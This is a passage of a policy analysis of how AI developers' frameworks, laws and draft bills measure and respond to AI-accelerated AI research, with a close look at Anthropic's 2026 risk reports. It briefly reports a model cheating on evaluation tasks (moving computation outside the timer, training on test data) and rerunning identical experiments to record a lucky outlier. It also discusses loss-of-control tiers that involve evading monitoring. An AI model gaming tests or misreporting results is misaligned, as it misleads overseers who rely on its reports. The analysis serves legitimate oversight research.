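| Attribution rule | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model causes the acceleration |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal group | The company |
| Required action | Company safety plan; delay only in some cases | Halt until safeguards meet a Critical standard | Stronger security and a safety case |

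Anthropic's attribution rule is the easiest to satisfy because automation only has to be a plausible cause. Under the other two policies, the company can argue that no one has shown AI to be the cause.

### Other developers

Amazon's 2025 framework has a level trigger for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, but no rate trigger to detect an acceleration before that point. Microsoft's 2025 framework tracks "advanced autonomy", which includes the ability to do AI research and other expert work. This measures what a model can do alone, so it would also miss a speed-up from people and AI working together.

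Neither Meta's 2025 framework nor xAI's had a trigger for self-improvement. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, and its main measure for loss of control was how often xAI's models lie on a benchmark. A model could do well on that benchmark and still make its developer's research ten times as fast.

None of the twelve policies METR counted at the end of 2025 came from a Chinese company, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had no comparable public triggers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but it isn't binding on those companies.

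### What the companies promise to do

On paper, OpenAI has promised the most drastic response. At High, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that this standard did not exist yet. The halt could therefore last for years or end as soon as OpenAI wrote the standard. Taken literally, this rule only requires OpenAI to *specify* the safeguards, but another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

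The Critical level for cybersecurity carries the same response, so OpenAI's pause in August 2026 gives some idea of what a halt might look like. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after a security breach and signs that a model might have reached that level. Smaller training runs continued.

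OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The LessWrong critique calls this an escape hatch. The conditions limit this option, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. A lower standard would also end any halt sooner.

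Anthropic's response is milder. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how it has softened since the early policies that promised a pause. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

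When its models meet the research threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than its bug-bounty participants do together
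- publish its progress and findings, with review by at least one outsider.

A company can do most of this without slowing down, and some of it was finished before the threshold was met. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026 and completed the bug-finding goal in October, three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It is good that the work was done in time, but a trigger has no effect if the measure it requires is already in place.

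The industry-wide recommendations are much stricter. Under them, a developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic commits to meeting this standard only if its competitors' position requires it to.

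Anthropic's duty to delay depends on where its competitors stand. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has made that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can make such an argument, it must match their level of protection, and delay until it does. If a close competitor has weak protections, or Anthropic can't tell how strong they are, Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

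The duty would apply if one company's AI improved itself so fast that it left the others behind, which is the takeoff Yudkowsky feared, but not if several companies accelerated together. Anthropic also accepts that it often won't have enough information to tell which case applies.

Anthropic's acceleration test concerns the pace of a whole series of models, but its duty to delay and its requirement for outside review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. Anthropic's November decision rested on future models, and by its own assessment its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. The duty to delay could still apply, because it also covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop. But the guaranteed outside review covers only reports on highly capable models, so it might not start until the company named one.

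Anthropic seems to consider its rules on pace unfinished. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The think tank RAND defines five levels of security. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends about the third for a model that reaches the acceleration level and about the fourth for one that reaches the automation level. The company also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it uses such a model widely inside Google. Stronger security protects against theft but does not slow the research.

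The three responses get stricter as the triggers get later, and neither company has promised to stop early. Anthropic acts at a 2x speedup, or when it expects one, but may continue development at full speed. OpenAI must stop, but possibly only after years' worth of progress.

| Policy | Takeoff has begun when... | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could do all the company's research for up to five times the cost of its staff | Leading, level |
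| Anthropic, acceleration | AI improves at twice its fastest unaided pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems set to go faster still | Lagging if observed, leading if forecast |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable engineer would | Leading, uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent surpasses human scientists, or new generations arrive five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | One leading, one lagging |
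| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | One lagging, one leading |
| Amazon (2025) | AI could develop frontier models without human researchers | Leading, level |
| Microsoft (2025) | No separate definition; AI could do expert work alone, including AI research | Leading, level |
| Meta and xAI (2025) | No definition | None |
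| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (end of 2025) | No comparable published policy | None |

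## What do laws and draft laws measure?

Legal triggers are harder to change than a company's own, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. But none of the main AI laws passed by December 2026 includes a trigger based on the speed of AI progress. These laws cover models based on their training compute and mostly leave developers to decide what counts as dangerous. Speed appears only in proposals, whose drafters have so far said little about how to measure it.

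### Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can add other models. The underlying legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so it identifies the leading models but does not measure how fast they are improving.

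Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that they will. They must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, lists loss of control and models "training other models" among the possible risks. Another recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers a model used only to help build the next commercial one.

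The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of that risk, and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. It also covers a model's development before release.

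The Code comes closest to measuring speed where it requires forecasts. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that its existing models have reached. Suppose a company forecasts in January that this is 24 months away, and in July that it is six months away. The time remaining has fallen by 18 months in six months, three times as much as it would have if the expected date hadn't changed. The Code doesn't require anyone to act on such revisions. A regulator could use them as an indicator of speed, although the company might only have corrected a bad forecast.

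### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own rules.

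The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

The law mentions loss of control but not automated AI research. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Faster research isn't an incident, so a company could report that its models had made research five times as fast and still have no catastrophic risk to declare.

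New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger.

| Text | Who is covered | Does internal use count? | Automated research or loss of control | Depends on rate of progress? | Status in December 2026 |
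|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Mostly not, if purely internal | Both, in a recital | No | In force, with enforcement |
| EU Code of Practice | The same models, if the developer has signed | During development of covered models | Both | Only through forecasts | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Yes | Loss of control | No | In force |
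| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | Loss of control | No | Passed, effective January 2027 |

The compute thresholds become less meaningful as algorithms improve, but regulators can change them. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. Neither process was designed for a takeoff that lasts months.

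### How OpenAI turns the duties into tiers

The European Code requires risk tiers that are measurable and based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies both this requirement and California's. Its definition of loss of control combines the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which comes from the European Code, with autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which comes from the California law.

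OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. The loss-of-control tiers are as follows:

| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Has about the impact of an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
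| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests whether it reaches scores chosen in advance as signs that it may have reached a new tier. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, and has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It then decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards.

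All three tiers describe levels, and each combines two abilities. A model that made research much faster but was bad at hiding its intentions would fit the first half of Tier 2 or 3 but not the second. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify such a model. The framework applies to internal use in only "some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight, and speeding up research is not one of them.

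OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does have a rate trigger, set at five times the pace of 2024. But OpenAI says the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document California law requires, and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that may go beyond the law. California's power to punish a company for breaking its own framework therefore probably doesn't cover OpenAI's promise to halt when progress becomes too fast.

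### Bills in the US Congress

The US government has already held back models without a dedicated law. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found it had similar capabilities. Officials had improvised a level trigger, with an earlier model as the standard.

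*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government formal power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

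Only the third, the SAFE AI Act, directly addresses the pace of progress. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Targeted News Service dates the release of their discussion draft to 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

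The choice between capabilities and inputs matters because, if CAISI limited only the growth of training compute, a company could comply even while AI sped up its algorithmic progress. A limit on effective compute would prevent this, but it would require measuring algorithmic efficiency, which researchers can estimate only roughly. The quoted clause doesn't specify a measure, baseline or time window, so CAISI and the companies would have to choose them.

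CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated research. An inspector could enforce such a rule without measuring speed, by checking the company's permission lists and whether human approval is more than a formality.

Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the bill's delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

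A draft bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar provides for alerts on significant capability jumps. (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators in September that would also override state AI laws.) An alert requires a measure of capability, an earlier model for comparison and a number for "significant". Even with all three, an alert system could miss an acceleration. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year on a capability index through three releases of 5 points each, and any gain of 5 points or more triggers an alert. If the company doubles its pace to 30 points a year but releases a model every month, each release gains only 2.5 points and none triggers an alert.

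### Banning recursive self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the next Congress.

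A narrower ban would answer part of that objection but would need a definition of self-improvement. If a law banned every use of AI to improve AI, it would prohibit routine work such as writing code to filter training data, which Amodei points out companies have given to models for years. If it banned only development with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one person approve each training run. A workable ban would have to list the decisions that people must make or limit the share of the work that AI may do. There is no reliable measure of that share yet.

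### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 proposal avoids some of these problems. After a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The proposal is part of an outline for legislation, so it doesn't legally bind any company.

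A regulator could enforce a wait without knowing the normal pace of progress or how much of an acceleration AI had caused. It would still need to know three things:

- whether the new model is significantly more capable, and than which other model
- when its training ended
- whether anyone used it to improve future models.

A company could avoid the first condition by training many slightly better models, unless the law compared each one with the best model that had already completed its wait. Suppose the best such model scores 150 on an index and "significantly" means at least 5 points better. Models scoring 152 and 154 could go straight into research, but one scoring 156 would have to wait, even though it is only 2 points better than the one before.

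The end of training is also ambiguous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, starting "after training". Its wording doesn't make clear whether staff may use an unfinished model for research before then. Staff could also run the new model for safety tests during the wait and later train its successor on the output. Inspectors would need records of how the company used both the model and its output.

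In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effects of a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027. The median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, are a delay of about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland assumed that the rule applies to every small improvement, which avoids having to define "significantly".

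*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both results depend on one takeoff model, their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. But the reason the delays are short is convincing and would apply in most takeoff models.

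Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day experiment more harshly, likening it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. Anthropic itself calls the experiment only a "first small step". Lifland sees some value in practising the method, but would prefer a longer wait and limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Such limits would depend on how each company classifies its compute.

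### A letter, an accord and China's plans

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" treats the lack of measuring tools as a problem in itself. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The letter has no legal force. It also doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

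Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That is fair, but a request for tools doesn't need to specify what speed would be too fast. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and took the letter as proof that many employees expect research to accelerate soon.

The ambiguity of the word "pace" is a more practical problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean controlling *when* AI above a specified level is developed. Under that definition, a government could pace AI with a level trigger, without measuring a rate. If the letter's signatories mean a limit on how fast models improve, governments would also need a baseline and a common scale.

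In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could verify a company's records of compute, staff time and test scores, but meeting these deadlines doesn't require anyone to calculate how fast the company's models are improving.

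China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. If those standards cover development as well as release, they could require the records a regulator would need to calculate the speed of AI progress. The plan does not yet include a measure or threshold. The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither side would have a reason to use it if AI progress accelerated without accidents.

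### Who would choose the numbers?

In September 2026, a group of campaign organisations urged the Senate to set binding safety standards, because AI companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, also called for mandatory independent testing before companies use models internally. This would close a gap in laws such as California's, under which a company cannot cross a threshold for research speed unless it has defined one.

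The proposed federal framework would not give the government a number to use. In comments on it in June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Its main worry was that Congress could quickly override state laws and then spend years developing the measures meant to replace them. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this danger by letting states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

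An agency could also act on its own judgement until better measures exist. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that it is not arbitrary or secret. Lifland replies that disputed judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, but that the government should still have the power to block models because the alternative is to trust the companies.

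David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion has some basis. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it put the company's business interests first. Hashim's complaint was that the bill was too *weak* and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

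Amodei asks for more in his November essay. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would not usually ask for these terms.

Whether the waiting period would favour Anthropic depends on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared a new model with the best one from any company, only the leaders would have to wait, and their rivals could catch up. If it compared the model with the same developer's previous one, even a company far behind would have to wait after every large improvement, which would help the leaders.

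## What happened when companies applied these triggers to their own models?

The laws leave developers to define these thresholds, so companies themselves have made the decisions so far about whether AI research has become too fast. Anthropic has published the most about how it decides. It found three times between February and August 2026 that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research, with less confidence each time.

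### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher and was therefore far from automating all of the company's research.

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal test suite. On a second suite it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

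The finding rested mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on the model's tools would probably turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task and lacked the information about the company needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

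In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. In the original version of its review, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

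METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The method is still biased, because people can misread a question in either direction, and a company that checks only the worrying answers will correct only the mistakes that make its model look more capable than it is.

The range of possible answers was a bigger problem. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the unanimous result could not show that they thought the chance was very low. Anthropic would have recorded the same result whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

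Staff could also tell from the survey's wording which answer would be convenient. Anthropic put the safety level at stake in the title, stated in the first line that it would use the answers to rule that level out or in, and placed the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "less than 1%". It was also sceptical of such surveys in general, because developers in its own trials had misjudged how much AI helped them.

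Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the direction. Second, Anthropic's rating also covered research in every dangerous field, because Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had not argued for it.

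METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A developer has no record of public use to rely on when it decides whether to release a model, or when it uses a model only internally.

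### Mythos Preview and the bend in the trend

By April the task tests were even less useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview passed every level equivalent to four or eight hours of skilled work. Three of the tasks also had a level equivalent to 40 hours, and the model passed two of those.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Level equivalent to 40 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
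| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 190x | 399x | 300x |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% |

Even this comparison depends on the tools testers give the model. The older Opus 4.6 had reached 427x on the first task with an experimental set of tools, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard set. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. In one task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained its forecasting model on the test data. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

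Anthropic repeated its survey with 18 staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had in February, but it didn't do so. The raw answers had hardly changed since February, when five of 16 dissented, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. If the questions were comparable, the survey was not very sensitive to the ability it was supposed to measure.

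The tests and the survey were inconclusive. Anthropic based its finding mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how research was going, and thought the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement.

It did publish some of the model's mistakes. In one session, an employee caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. The model also wrongly reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the target for the progress so far. In another session, after the model had finished optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best.

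These are good reasons not to let the model run a project alone. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a careless assistant can still save its users a lot of time. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to speed up research dramatically without being able to replace many senior researchers. It reasoned that AI research already receives so much talent and computing power that only an extraordinary narrow skill would make a large difference, and that staff would notice such a skill. METR's example of AI that does everything except choose the direction is a fair objection to this reasoning.

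### Four reasons for denying a doubling

Mythos Preview had also scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, and by some ways of fitting the trend line, the rate of progress had more than doubled. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic began by interviewing the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would help competitors. It gave outside reviewers more information.

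Interviews about particular breakthroughs can miss AI help that is spread across many small tasks. Suppose AI writes the code for every experiment, so that a team tests three ideas a week instead of two. The researcher who had the successful idea will truthfully say that AI did not suggest it, even though AI helped the team find it sooner. METR later judged that a mix of causes probably started the acceleration, which gives Anthropic's account some support.

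Anthropic also argued that the bend in the trend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is correct but not reassuring, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one would presumably speed it up more. By Anthropic's reasoning, the trend could never be evidence that a company's newest model speeds up research, and the company would learn that model's effect only after building the next one.

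The argument from productivity was that the fourfold gain reported by staff would not translate into a doubling of progress, which in Anthropic's view needed about ten times as much. Later figures allow a rough check. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12x, according to Cotra, and METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. If both figures are right, AI caused the whole increase, and better software supplies half of all progress, then the exponent *a* from the earlier formula is

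ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44

because software progress has to triple for the total to double. Anthropic's April estimate implied about 0.3, so its claim that doubling progress would take a 40x gain now looks too high. But even with the larger exponent, a 4x gain speeds up total progress only about 1.4 times. Anthropic's conclusion about April therefore holds up better than the number it used to defend it.

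Cotra gets a similar figure without using the staff reports. She estimates that doubling progress would at first require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Finally, Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic conceded that it had checked only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed. The exercise is good evidence that the model was not making great discoveries on its own, but a doubling doesn't require such discoveries if AI makes enough ordinary work faster.

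The interviews and the point about timing concern past progress. Anthropic's assessment of how Mythos Preview would affect future progress relied on the productivity estimate and the follow-up on early claims, and staff had been using the model for only six weeks. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Model 2 and the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July, rates the risk from automated research as "low", one step worse than February's "very low". Anthropic now says AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

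Outsiders can't use the strongest model Anthropic assessed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use this model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. The company was less sure about this model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

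Anthropic had built a new test, called CoBench, to replace them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model has to find the root causes of technical problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, so the test would be hard enough to tell newer models apart.

| Model | Problems diagnosed |
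|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks would indicate full substitution for its researchers | 85% |

The gap between 62.8% and 85% is hard to interpret. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers its score more than those of other models, so part of Model 2's lead over it comes from how the problems were chosen. No model had reached 85%, so nobody could check whether a model that did could replace the staff. Every problem in the test also has a known answer that someone at Anthropic had already thought worth finding. Real research includes deciding which problems to work on, and a model could reach 85% without being good at that. A model could also speed up research a great deal while scoring well below 85%.

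CoBench detected an improvement that barely showed on the company's capability index. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic trained it for internal work and neglected many general skills. If so, a company could build a much better AI researcher with little change in its index.

Anthropic's threshold also covers other fields. The report looks at some of them, but with even less evidence. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

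### How early is an early warning?

Anthropic regards a doubled pace as an early warning. It most fears a feedback loop that brings "something like a 10³–10¹⁰× effective scaleup within a year". If this means growth in effective compute, it corresponds to a fairly small multiple of the normal pace, because doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year, growth of 10³ in one year is about 3.1 times the normal pace, and 10¹⁰ is about 10.5 times.

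On that baseline, a warning at twice the pace comes before the dangerous range begins. But Anthropic calculated an average of 35x a year for its 2025 policy. If that is the baseline, growth of 10³ in a year is slightly less than double the pace, so progress would enter the dangerous range just before the warning. How much notice the trigger gives therefore depends on a baseline that nobody has measured well.

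The wording Anthropic applied in August had taken effect on 8 July, one week before the end of the period the report covered. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He expects the company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

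METR was less reassuring than Anthropic, and in November found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, concluded that the threshold had been crossed. She compared the published findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy but did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra quotes a filing from that month in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner makes a stronger claim, that the company said it had met the threshold on the basis of future models.

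Outside evaluators also have to use judgement, often on evidence that the company supplies. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. METR had far better access in a later 11-week study.

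### Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

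The 88% is weak evidence because a change that took a programmer three days counts the same as one that an agent finished after a one-sentence instruction. If the 12% of changes made without people now took no human time, and each of the others took half as long as before, coding would be about 2.3 times as fast, but the figure would still be 88%.

The steady index is better evidence, unless AI was making up for a slowdown in something else. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. As with Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview, the company had to judge the cause of an unusually good result, and outsiders have little way to check that judgement.

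Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, used loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old pace. The pace may also have picked up since October.

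Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines its acceleration level only by whether progress is substantially faster than in the past, so a large contribution from AI would not be enough to reach it. That contribution might well be enough to reach OpenAI's High level, which depends on how much AI helps each researcher.

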